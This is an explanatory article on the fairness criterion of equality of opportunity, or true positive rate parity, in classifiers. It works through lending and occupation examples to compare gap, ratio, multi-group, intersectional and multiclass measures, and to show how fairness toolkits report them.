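# Equality of opportunity and true positive rate parity in classifiers, from two groups to a single score over many classes

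## What does equality of opportunity ask of a classifier?

Equality of opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules, usually learned from data, that sort people or things into classes. A classifier meets the criterion when people who truly belong to a class have the same chance of being assigned to it, whatever their gender, race or other sensitive attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the criterion its current name and definition in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The phrase is much older in political philosophy, where it covers far more than error rates.

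Equality of opportunity is mathematically the same as a condition that the researcher Nancy Cole arrived at in 1973, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) describe in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 had prompted a decade of research, including Cole's, into whether school and employment tests discriminated. The field lost momentum soon after 1976, and Cole wrote in 2001 that it had never produced an analysis that could settle whether a test was fair.

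### Counting errors by group

A classifier uses what a decision-maker knows about a person (the features) to guess something unknown (the true label). The simplest case has two labels, 1 and 0. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as a credit score, and return 1 when the score passes a threshold. A sensitive group is a set of people who share a value of an attribute such as race, gender or age.

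For example, a lender has 200 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The true label is 1 for applicants who would repay and 0 for those who would not. The prediction is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. In real lending, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so we assume here that every applicant's true label is known.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 80 | 30 |
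| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 20 | 20 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 20 | 30 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 80 | 120 |

The rates that matter are all ratios of these counts, and the thing to watch is the denominator.

- The **true positive rate (TPR)** is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves: 80 of 100 in group A and 30 of 50 in group B, or 0.8 and 0.6.
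- The **false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves: 20 of 100 and 30 of 150, so 0.2 in both groups.
- The **base rate** is the share of the whole group that would repay, 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B.
- The **approval rate** ignores repayment altogether: 100 of 200 against 60 of 200, or 0.5 and 0.3.

### The definition, and why it favours one label

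For two groups and two labels, Hardt and colleagues define equal opportunity as the condition

P(predicted 1 | group 0, true 1) = P(predicted 1 | group 1, true 1)

Each side is one group's TPR, the probability that a member whose true label is 1 receives a positive prediction. The lender fails because its TPR is 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B. A creditworthy applicant from group B has a 40% chance of being refused, twice the chance for a creditworthy applicant from group A.

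True positive rate parity can require a classifier to select different numbers of qualified people from each group. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives a hiring example in which 10 of 20 male applicants and 6 of 10 female applicants are good matches for a job. If the firm hires 5 of the 10 well-matched men, parity requires it to hire 3 of the 6 well-matched women.

The definition covers only people whose true label is 1, which Hardt and colleagues intend to be the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan or being admitted to a college. They argue that people who would pay back a loan should have an equal opportunity of getting one. The criterion doesn't constrain decisions about people who would default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, make the same point in terms of errors, explaining that a false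 negative is a denied opportunity when acceptance is desirable.

The type of error that does the harm depends on the setting. Zafar, Valera and colleagues developed criteria closely related to those of Hardt and colleagues, at the same time, in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016). For loans, they too would equalise false negative rates, so that no group's deserving applicants are disproportionately refused. For pretrial risk assessment, where a false positive can put an innocent person in jail, they suggest equalising false positive rates.

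The result therefore depends on which label is coded as positive. Barocas and colleagues warn that models of credit risk commonly treat default as the "positive" class. If the lender's data are recoded that way, the TPR becomes the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses, which is 80 of 100 in group A and 120 of 150 in group B, or 0.8 in both. The same 400 decisions now pass the test of equal TPRs. A report of equal true positive rates is thus uninformative unless the reader knows which label was coded as 1.

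### Two neighbouring criteria

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues define alongside equality of opportunity, requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true label. With two labels, this means that the groups have equal TPRs and equal FPRs. Any classifier that satisfies equalized odds therefore satisfies equality of opportunity, but the reverse need not hold.

Demographic parity leaves the true label out. It requires only that

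P(predicted 1 | group 0) = P(predicted 1 | group 1)

so that each group has the same approval rate. The lender meets none of the three criteria. Its FPRs do match, but that is only half of equalized odds.

We can vary the decisions in group B while leaving group A unchanged, with a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and an approval rate of 0.5.

| Approvals in group B | TPR | FPR | Approval rate | Criteria met |
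|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who would repay, 30 who would not | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | None |
| 40 who would repay, 30 who would not | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.35 | Equality of opportunity, equalized odds |
| 40 who would repay, 60 who would not | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Equality of opportunity, demographic parity |
| 25 who would repay, 75 who would not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Demographic parity |

No row meets all three because a group's approval rate equals TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate). If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by (TPR − FPR) × (the difference in base rates), which in the second row is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. This difference is zero only when the base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR, and if TPR equals FPR, approval carries no information about repayment. Barocas and colleagues prove the corresponding result for scores, provided the true label takes only two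 values.

Equality of opportunity on its own is less demanding and can hold together with demographic parity even when base rates differ, as the third row shows. Google's *Fairness*, a page of an online machine-learning course, gives another example. In the majority group, 18 of 64 people have the preferred label, and in the minority group, 9 of 36 do. The classifier gives a positive prediction to a third of the people with that label in each group and to a quarter of each group overall, so both criteria hold.

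### The case against demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues propose their criteria to fix what they see as two serious flaws in demographic parity. Both objections build on *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011).

The first flaw is that demographic parity does not ensure fairness. In the last row of the table, the lender chooses carefully in group A and approves half of group B at random. The approval rates are identical, but half of group B's creditworthy applicants are refused, and three quarters of the loans in that group go to people who will default. The lender need not be malicious. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen when the lender has little or no training data on one group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a decision-maker deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that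 their later failure seems to justify discrimination against it.

The objection is sound, but part of it also applies to equality of opportunity. Suppose the lender approves 80% of group B at random. It then approves 40 of the 50 who would repay and 120 of the 150 who would not. The TPR is 0.8 and the criterion holds, even though the selection is as careless as before. Equalized odds would rule this out. Hardt and colleagues defend the weaker criterion by arguing that it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by predicting better. The lender does bear losses on the 120 bad loans, but the borrowers may be harmed too. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that a loan someone cannot repay may damage their credit score.

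Hardt and colleagues also object that demographic parity can make a classifier less useful. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who would repay, 100 of 200 in group A and 50 of 200 in group B. Demographic parity forbids this because the approval rates, 0.5 and 0.25, are unequal. To comply, the lender must either refuse people in group A who would repay or lend to people in group B who would not. They argue that a prediction that matches the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory, and that a criterion that excludes it can greatly reduce accuracy for no good reason. Their case study of US credit scores supports this objection.

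How far this second argument reaches depends on how much one trusts the true label. Zafar and colleagues side with Hardt and colleagues where reliable labels exist, but think demographic parity particularly appealing where they do not, for instance where the training data record past hiring or lending decisions by biased people. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* lists further grounds for leaving the label out:

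- Errors in measuring the outcome may differ between groups.
- One decision may be better for the person whatever the label, as release is better than detention.
- The link between group and outcome may itself be unjust, even where the data describe it accurately.

If group B's base rate of 0.25 results from earlier exclusion from credit, then calling the perfect predictor non-discriminatory assumes much of what is in dispute. The objection about careless selection is harder to answer, because equal approval rates don't limit how badly a lender chooses within a group.

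### Why a perfect predictor always passes

If the prediction equals the true label for everyone, then everyone with label 1 receives a 1. The TPR is therefore 1 in every group, whatever its base rate, and equality of opportunity holds. The FPR is 0 in every group, so equalized odds holds too.

Hardt and colleagues argue that their criterion becomes easier to meet as a predictor becomes more accurate, so improving accuracy, the ordinary aim of machine learning, also serves fairness. For example, if no group's false negative rate exceeds 5%, every group's true positive rate lies between 0.95 and 1, so no two groups' rates can differ by more than 0.05.

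Higher overall accuracy does not guarantee a smaller gap between the TPRs. Suppose the lender improves only in group A, approving 90 of its creditworthy applicants instead of 80. Accuracy across all 400 applicants rises from 77.5% to 80%, but the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.3. Greater accuracy narrows the gap when it comes from approving more creditworthy applicants in the group with the lower TPR.

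A classifier can meet these criteria without being accurate. A lender who refuses everybody has a TPR of 0 in both groups and satisfies all three. Useful classifiers fall between that lender and the perfect one, and they don't achieve parity automatically. Barocas and colleagues note that even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in groups with different base rates.

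### One criterion under several names

Hardt and colleagues use "equality of opportunity" and "equal opportunity" interchangeably. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) gives "true positive rate (TPR) parity" as another name for this condition. The true positive rate is also called recall or sensitivity, so "equal recall" means the same thing.

Equality of opportunity is also called "equal false negative rates", because every creditworthy applicant is either approved or refused, which makes the false negative rate equal to 1 − TPR. The lender's false negative rates are 0.2 and 0.4, and their gap is the same size as the TPR gap, with the opposite sign. Zafar and colleagues' term "disparate mistreatment" is broader and covers unequal misclassification rates of any kind. Only its false-negative version is equivalent to a failure of equality of opportunity.

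Equalized odds is also called "separation" and, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes, "error rate balance". Demographic parity is also called "statistical parity", "independence" and sometimes "group fairness", although many writers use "group fairness" for all criteria that compare groups.

Equal TPRs do not ensure equal accuracy, although *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) explains TPR parity as making the model's accuracy equivalent between subgroups. In the third row of the table above, both groups have a TPR of 0.8, but the lender decides correctly on 80% of group A and only 65% of group B because it approves many more defaulters in group B.

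### What an "oblivious" test leaves out

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious when it depends only on the joint distribution of the true label, the group and the prediction (or score). For the lender, the eight counts in the first table give this information. Anyone who has them can check all three criteria without seeing the applicants' incomes, the classifier's code or its training data.

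This is useful in practice because many scores are proprietary, and outsiders can often only compare them with outcomes. An auditor still needs group membership and true labels to run the test. Google lists the need for group data as one of the criterion's drawbacks.

Obliviousness also limits what any such test can establish, as Hardt and colleagues show with two invented populations. In the first, the most accurate score adds together two features. One, such as an applicant's financial activity, is correlated with the outcome and related to the group only through the outcome. The other is group membership itself, or a surrogate such as the language spoken at home. This score marks people up or down for the group they belong to, and Hardt and colleagues say it seems to be "profiling". In the second population, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups. The most accurate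 score there is wealth itself, with no reference to group.

Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that label, group and score have exactly the same joint distribution in both populations. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for both scores. Both fail equalized odds, though many people would object only to the first. Examining the features would not settle the matter without assumptions about what they mean or what causes what. Hardt and colleagues therefore present their criteria as a way to find potential problems that need closer study of the particular case. They do not treat passing as proof of fairness or failing as proof of unfairness.

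## How is the gap between groups measured?

A classifier hardly ever gives two groups exactly the same true positive rate, so the practical question is how far apart the rates are. For two groups and one class, the simplest measure is the signed gap:

signed gap = TPR of group A − TPR of group B

For the lender in the loan example, the gap in true positive rates is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Subtracting in the other order gives −0.2, so readers can't interpret the sign unless the author states the order. The absolute gap is 0.2 either way.

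Dropping the sign can hide a difference between two classifiers. Suppose a rival lender approves 60% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 80% in group B. Both lenders have an absolute gap of 0.2, but the first favors group A and the rival favors group B. For this reason, *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) proposes comparing two models by subtracting one signed gap from the other. Here that gives 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, whereas subtracting the absolute gaps would give 0.

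The third common measure is the TPR ratio, usually the smaller rate divided by the larger, so that 1 means parity. For the lender it is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A ratio can also compare false negative rates, and dividing the lender's larger rate by the smaller gives 0.4 / 0.2 = 2.

### A ratio of successes or a ratio of mistakes

Unlike the absolute gap, the ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals of creditworthy people, and the discrepancy grows as classifiers improve.

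| | TPRs | Absolute gap | TPR ratio | False negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2 |
| A more accurate lender | 0.98 and 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 2 |

The more accurate lender has a TPR ratio of 0.98, which is close to parity, but it refuses creditworthy people in one group twice as often as in the other. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model detected 75.4% of women's past heart attacks and 89.0% of men's. The TPR ratio is about 0.85, but the model missed 24.6% of the women's heart attacks and 11.0% of the men's, a ratio of 2.2.

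That model would pass the "four-fifths rule", a threshold of 0.8 that many fairness papers apply to ratios. The rule comes from US employment law, where failing it is preliminary evidence of discrimination. *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, warns that the rule isn't valid outside that setting.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They asked five sets of authors why they had used differences, and all five answered that earlier work had done so. Their mathematical argument rests on an identity:

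1 − (smaller rate / larger rate) = absolute gap / larger rate

No rate is greater than 1, so the gap cannot exceed the left-hand side. A ratio close to 1 therefore guarantees a small gap, but a small gap can occur with almost any ratio.

The identity also shows that the advice helps little with true positive rates. These are near 1 in an accurate classifier, so dividing the gap by the larger rate barely changes it. For rates of 0.98 and 0.96, the gap is 0.02 and the left-hand side is 0.0204. Yeh and colleagues measure equality of opportunity by false negative rates, which are near 0 in an accurate classifier, so the division magnifies the gap.

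The false negative ratio does not show how many people the mistakes affect. It is 2 for both lenders, but per 1,000 creditworthy applicants in each group, the original lender refuses 200 more people in group B than in group A, while the more accurate lender refuses 20 more in the worse-served group. With only two groups, it seems best to publish both rates, from which a reader can work out every measure above.

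### Measuring bias by the sample needed to detect it

In January 2026, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, proposed a measure that behaves partly like a difference and partly like a ratio. They take the two error rates as given and ask how large a sample a chi-squared test, a standard test for comparing proportions, would need to detect the difference. The smaller the sample, the greater the bias. For error rates e₁ and e₂ the formula is

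N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂)]²

The two z values depend on how much certainty the tester wants. Changing them multiplies every N by the same constant, so it never changes which of two classifiers counts as more biased.

The lender's false negative rates of 0.2 and 0.4 give N = 88. The more accurate lender's rates of 0.02 and 0.04 have the same ratio but give an N of about 1,200, so the second lender appears much less biased when measured by N. With the difference fixed at 0.1, however, lowering the error rates from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0 and 0.1 reduces N from 319 to 42. Replacing both error rates with true positive rates leaves N unchanged, so the user doesn't have to choose between counting successes and counting mistakes.

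Ivrissimtzis and colleagues applied the three measures to published results for five face recognition algorithms. These are three of the five, compared on Asian women and Asian men, with ranks running from 1 (least biased) to 5:

| Algorithm | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap in points (rank) | False negative ratio (rank) | N (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 79.8% | 14.8 (5) | 1.73 (1) | 154 (2) |
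| 2 | 81.6% | 94.4% | 12.9 (4) | 3.32 (5) | 101 (5) |
| 5 | 90.0% | 96.8% | 6.8 (1) | 3.11 (4) | 214 (1) |

Algorithm 1 is the most biased of the five when measured by the gap but the least biased when measured by the ratio, because it misses so many faces of both sexes that even a large gap gives a modest ratio.

The case for N is strongest when errors are very rare. If two groups have error rates of one and two in a million, the ratio is still 2, but N is enormous, as it should be when almost nobody suffers an error. However, N measures how easy a disparity is to detect, which may not reflect how much harm the disparity does. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use N only to rank classifiers, derive the formula only for two groups, and expect that a different statistical test could produce different rankings.

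### Three or more groups

With more groups there are several gaps, and someone has to decide how to condense them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, call this step group-wise aggregation. (A classifier with many classes also needs a way to combine the results over classes.)

Suppose the lender also serves groups C and D, with a TPR of 0.9 in each. The four rates are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, their mean is 0.8, and they deviate from it by 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The table applies five measures to this lender and a competitor. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists four of them with their formulas. In the table, T is a group's TPR, M is the mean of the group TPRs and K is the number of groups.

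| Measure | Formula | Lender (0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9) | Competitor (0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | max T − min T | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | max of abs(T − M) | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Mean deviation | sum of abs(T − M) / K | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Variance | sum of (T − M)² / (K − 1) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Worst-group rate | min T | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The difference between the largest and smallest rates is the same for both lenders, because it ignores every group between the extremes. The competitor is fairer by the largest deviation, but the original lender is fairer by the mean deviation and the variance. The original lender leaves one group far behind the other three, while the competitor leaves two groups behind, and no formula can determine which is worse.

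Han and colleagues show that several of these measures belong to one family. Each is calculated by raising every deviation to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. A larger p gives more weight to the groups with the largest deviations. For the lender, p = 1 gives the mean deviation, 0.1, and p = 2 gives 0.12. As p grows, the result approaches the largest deviation, 0.2.

The worst-group rate measures how well the worst-off group does, not how far apart the groups are. A third lender that approved 60% of creditworthy applicants in all four groups would score a perfect 0 on the first four measures, though group B would gain nothing and the rest would lose. *M²FGB* (2025), which proposes a training method aimed at the worst-off group, objects to scoring closer rates as always better, as gap measures do. The third lender's equal rates would not improve its worst-group rate.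 But the worst-group rate also would not fall if groups C and D pulled further ahead, so it cannot show whether equality of opportunity holds.

### Half the gap or all of it

With two groups, adding the absolute deviations from the overall TPR gives the full gap between the groups' TPRs, and averaging them gives half the gap, because the overall TPR lies between the two rates. For example, the lender with groups A and B approves 110 of 150 creditworthy applicants, an overall TPR of 0.733. Group A's TPR is 0.067 above this and group B's is 0.133 below, so the deviations add up to 0.2 and average 0.1.

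*Fair Enough* includes both versions. Han and colleagues average the deviations in their list of existing formulas, but say they use the unweighted sum when they compare methods for reducing bias. A score of 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in another may therefore describe identical classifiers. With more groups, the sum can exceed the distance between the highest and lowest rates, as it does for the lender with four groups, where the sum is 0.4.

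### Groups defined by two attributes

A classifier can treat men and women alike, and Black and white people alike, while treating Black women badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Race, gender and the true label are independent of one another, and each is evenly split. The classifier accepts all Black men and all white women and nobody else. The TPR is 0.5 for men, women, Black people and white people, but 0 for Black women and white men. Separate checks by race and by gender would therefore show parity and miss the gap.

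A court faced the same problem in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) recounts that the court refused to let them sue specifically as Black women, rather than on behalf of Black people or of women.

Checking race and gender separately can miss gaps between their combinations because the TPR for Black people, for example, is a weighted average of the TPRs for Black men and Black women, and averaging can cancel differences. If all four combinations have equal TPRs, then TPRs are also equal across races and across genders. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) treats this property as essential for any intersectional measure. Because of the averaging, the largest gap between combinations is always at least as large as the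 gap by race or by gender alone, so finding a larger one is not surprising in itself.

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden differences between subgroups in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Its TPR was 0.805 for Black patients overall, but 0.944 for Black women insured through Medicare and 0.400 for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 0.400 is based on only five deaths, so one more correct prediction would have raised it to 0.6. Rates based on more deaths varied less. The TPR was 0.747 for white patients overall and between 0.683 and 0.782 in their four largest subgroups, each with at least 41 deaths.

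Narrowing a gap for one attribute does not necessarily narrow the gaps for combinations of attributes. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, examined cases in which a bias-reduction method narrowed a gap by race or by sex on US census data. In 69.9% of them, an intersectional gap widened or accuracy fell in the worst-off intersectional group, but rerunning the unmodified model with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time.

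A low TPR for a combination of groups may also be just the sum of two separate disadvantages. If the TPRs are 0.9 for white men, 0.8 for white women, 0.8 for Black men and 0.7 for Black women, then being Black and being a woman each lower the TPR by 0.1, and the combination has no additional effect. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, studied how language models describe invented people and found that audits often mistake this pattern for an intersectional effect. On synthetic data with no such effect, the usual test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups. The distinction helps explain a gap but does not excuse it, since qualified Black women in the example are still wrongly refused 30% of the time, compared with 10% for qualified white men.

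Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect classifier can achieve parity for every conceivable subgroup, because it is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassifies. They therefore check only subgroups that simple rules on protected attributes can define. Finding the largest violation among these subgroups is still computationally hard in the worst case, but they found that ordinary learning algorithms work for this search in practice.

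### What the toolkits report

The published gap often depends on a software default. By default, Fairlearn returns the largest group TPR minus the smallest, which is 0.2 for the original lender. An optional setting returns the largest deviation from the overall TPR, which is 0.133. A companion function returns the smallest TPR divided by the largest, which is 0.75. Fairlearn checks combinations such as Black women only if the user supplies race and gender together.

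AIF360, another open-source toolkit, returns the difference between an "unprivileged" and a "privileged" group. It treats the group coded 1 as privileged unless the user changes the setting, so the result depends on how both the groups and the labels are coded.

TorchMetrics, a library of evaluation measures for machine learning, divides the lowest TPR by the highest and names the two groups in its output. This ratio can mislead when read alone. In an example from the library's documentation, Lightning AI's *Group Fairness*, a classifier that makes no mistakes scores 0, the worst possible value. Nobody in one of the two groups has a true label of 1, so that group has no TPR, and the library treats the missing rate as 0.

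## What changes when there are more than two classes?

Many classifiers choose among more than two classes. A hospital system may sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases, and recruitment software may predict a person's occupation from an online biography. Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds for any number of classes, but equality of opportunity only for a yes-or-no prediction with one advantaged outcome. Other researchers have extended equality of opportunity to more classes, but they disagree about how to treat the classifier's mistakes.

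### One class against the rest

The usual extension, known as "one-versus-rest" or "one-vs-all", treats each class in turn as the positive one and merges the others into a single negative class. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) use it in *Balancing out Bias* because the original criterion assumes a single advantaged class.

Suppose a classifier sorts biographies into surgeons, nurses and (other) physicians, and an auditor tests it on 100 women and 100 men from each occupation. With surgeons as the positive class, the TPR is the share of real surgeons whom the classifier labels surgeons. Repeating this for the other two occupations gives a table of classes by groups:

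| True occupation | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Physician | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the scoring is one-versus-rest; the classifier still chooses among all three occupations. Per-class parity requires the rates in each row to be equal:

P(predicted y | true y, group 0) = P(predicted y | true y, group 1), for every class y

This classifier meets the condition exactly. When a classifier doesn't, each class has its own gap, and researchers usually combine the gaps by taking their root mean square.

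### With two classes, parity for both is equalized odds

In the loan example, treating would-be repayers and would-be defaulters each as a positive class gives two rows:

| True class | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Would not repay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The TPR for would-be defaulters is 1 − FPR, so equal rates in the second row mean equal FPRs. Equal rates in both rows mean equalized odds.

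Counting both classes removes the problem of which label to code as 1, since swapping the codes only swaps the rows. It also makes the criterion stricter, because a lender with equal TPRs but unequal FPRs across groups satisfies equality of opportunity but fails per-class parity.

Equal opportunity applied to all classes is equivalent to equalized odds only when there are two classes, although Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) write in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* that it "becomes equivalent to equalized odds". With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so the TPR determines how often the classifier gives it. With three, there are two wrong answers, and the TPR determines only their combined rate.

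For two groups and K classes, equalized odds requires K × (K − 1) separate equalities, while per-class parity requires K. With two classes, both counts are 2. With three classes, they are 6 and 3, and with the 28 professions in the biography dataset that Han and colleagues use, they are 756 and 28.

### Equal recognition, different mistakes

The occupation classifier has a perfect table of TPRs. Here is where it puts the 100 women and 100 men from each occupation:

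| True occupation | Women: surgeon | Women: nurse | Women: physician | Men: surgeon | Men: nurse | Men: physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Nurse | 5 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Physician | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

Each half of the table is a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so the correct answers lie on the diagonal. The classifier recognises 70% of surgeons of either sex, but it labels all the women it misses as nurses and all the men it misses as physicians. A recruiter searching the labels for doctors of any kind would still find the misclassified men but not the misclassified women. The TPRs don't show this difference because they use only the diagonal.

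In *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022) reject the diagonal-only condition as a version of equalized odds. They argue that it treats all wrong predictions as having the same effect, whereas it matters to a patient which wrong diagnosis they receive. They instead require the groups to have identical confusion matrices.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) proves that a classifier satisfies full equalized odds if every off-diagonal rate, the rate at which one class is mistaken for another, is equal across groups. The rates for each true class add up to 1, so if the mistake rates are equal, the rates of correct answers are too. The surgeon example shows that equal rates of correct answers don't guarantee equal rates of each mistake.

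An auditor can also test for misdirected errors statistically. *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) takes one true class at a time, tabulates predictions by group, and runs a chi-square test of whether the groups share the same distribution. If the surgeons were treated identically, each of the two wrong classes would contain about 15 women and 15 men. Instead, all 30 misclassified women are in one class and all 30 misclassified men are in the other, which gives a chi-square statistic of 60. After a correction for testing three classes, a statistic above about 8.2 is significant at the 5% level. A test that compared only recognised with unrecognised surgeons would give a statistic of 0.

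Sabato and colleagues supplement such a test with a measure of the disparity's size. It is the share of people the classifier treats differently from a common baseline, with the baseline chosen to make that share as small as possible. For the 200 surgeons, the best baseline labels everyone correctly, and the classifier treats 30% of each group differently from it. The user may also declare some mistakes equivalent. If labelling a surgeon "nurse" counts as the same mistake as labelling a surgeon "physician", the share falls from 30% to 0. Choosing between comparing the diagonal and comparing the whole matrix is thus a judgment about which mistakes matter, and there are options in between. In predicting votes, for example, one might treat two similar parties as interchangeable and keep the rest separate.

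### From the whole matrix to the diagonal

*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) gives four definitions for use with a method that adjusts a trained classifier's predictions. The last column applies each definition to the occupation classifier.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Occupation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Term-by-term equality of odds | Every cell of the confusion matrix, as a share of its row | Fails |
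| Classwise equality of odds | The diagonal, and each class's "false detection rate" | Fails |
| Equality of opportunity | The diagonal only | Passes |
| Demographic parity | The share of the group that receives each label | Fails |

The "false detection rate" of a class, as Putzel and Lee calculate it, is its one-versus-rest FPR. For nurses, it is the share of non-nurses whom the classifier labels nurses, which is 40 of 200 women and 10 of 200 men. The classwise definition therefore accounts for the surgeons mislabeled as nurses.

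It doesn't catch every such pattern, because errors can cancel. Putzel and Lee point out that a group may do better on one kind of mistake and worse on another. Suppose that a different classifier recognises 70% of the people in each occupation and distributes the other 30% like this:

| True occupation | Wrong label for women | Wrong label for men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Nurse | Physician |
| Nurse | Physician | Surgeon |
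| Physician | Surgeon | Nurse |

For both sexes, every class has a TPR of 0.7 and a one-versus-rest FPR of 30 in 200. The classifier therefore passes the classwise test, even though no woman receives the same wrong label as a man in the same occupation.

A second weakness of the classwise definition is that a classifier can violate it even when the groups' confusion matrices are identical, because the merged "rest" may have a different make-up in each group. Suppose a classifier labels 20% of surgeons and no physicians as nurses, whatever their sex. If surgeons make up 10% of the women who are not nurses and 50% of the men who are not nurses, the FPRs for nurses are 2% and 10%. With unequal base rates, a classifier can therefore satisfy Putzel and Lee's first definition and violate their second, which they present as a loosening of the first. One-versus-rest TPRs don't have this problem,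 since everyone in the denominator belongs to the same true class.

Demographic parity is not a weaker version of the other conditions, although Putzel and Lee call it "even more relaxed". The occupation classifier meets the third definition but fails the fourth, demographic parity, because it labels 130 of 300 women as nurses and 100 of 300 men.

With two classes, equalized odds and demographic parity can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is uninformative. Grazioso and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, both can hold even when the base rates differ and the prediction is informative. For example, suppose a classifier recognises every nurse but can't distinguish surgeons from physicians, and labels half of each "surgeon" and half "physician". Of the women, 60% are nurses, 10% surgeons and 30% physicians; of the men, 60% are nurses, 30% surgeons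 and 10% physicians. Both groups receive the three labels in proportions of 60%, 20% and 20%, and their confusion matrices, normalised by true class, are identical. This happens because the groups differ only in their mix of surgeons and physicians, and Grazioso and colleagues expect such a coincidence to be very rare in practice.

### How much merging can hide

Grazioso and colleagues also measured how much of the disparity between groups an auditor misses by merging classes. They trained three-class models on two datasets and found the largest difference between groups in any cell of the confusion matrix. For each class in turn, they then merged the predictions for the other two classes and took the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps.

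| Data and groups | Gap after merging around class 1, 2, 3 | Largest gap in the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| US census records, by sex | 0.09, 0.33, 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Student outcomes, by gender and international status | 0.43, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.61 |

Grazioso and colleagues conclude that merging classes is an unreliable basis for an audit, but the census figures support only the narrower claim that such an audit can miss most of the disparity if it checks only one class. An auditor who compared only the first class with the other two merged would report a gap of 0.09, while one who repeated this for each class would find the full 0.33.

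The student data are a better reason for concern, because no merged version comes near 0.61. But some of the shortfall probably comes from averaging the figures over ten test samples, since the class with the largest gap can change from one sample to the next. The same comparison for demographic parity also falls short, by 0.07, even though checking each class in turn loses no information about demographic parity.

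### Two functions with confusing names

The company Holistic AI has an open-source fairness toolkit with a function for each approach. *Multiclass Equality of Opportunity* compares whole confusion matrices to test the condition Putzel and Lee call term-by-term equality of odds. *Multiclass True Rates* compares only the diagonals, which corresponds to their "equality of opportunity".

The documentation runs both functions on the same ten invented people, in three groups and three classes. The whole-matrix function returns 0.796 and the diagonal function 0.667. Both figures can be reproduced by hand:

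1. For each pair of groups and each true class, the diagonal function takes the absolute TPR gap. The whole-matrix function adds up the absolute differences along the row and halves the total.
2. Each function averages its results over the classes.
3. Each function averages again over the pairs of groups.

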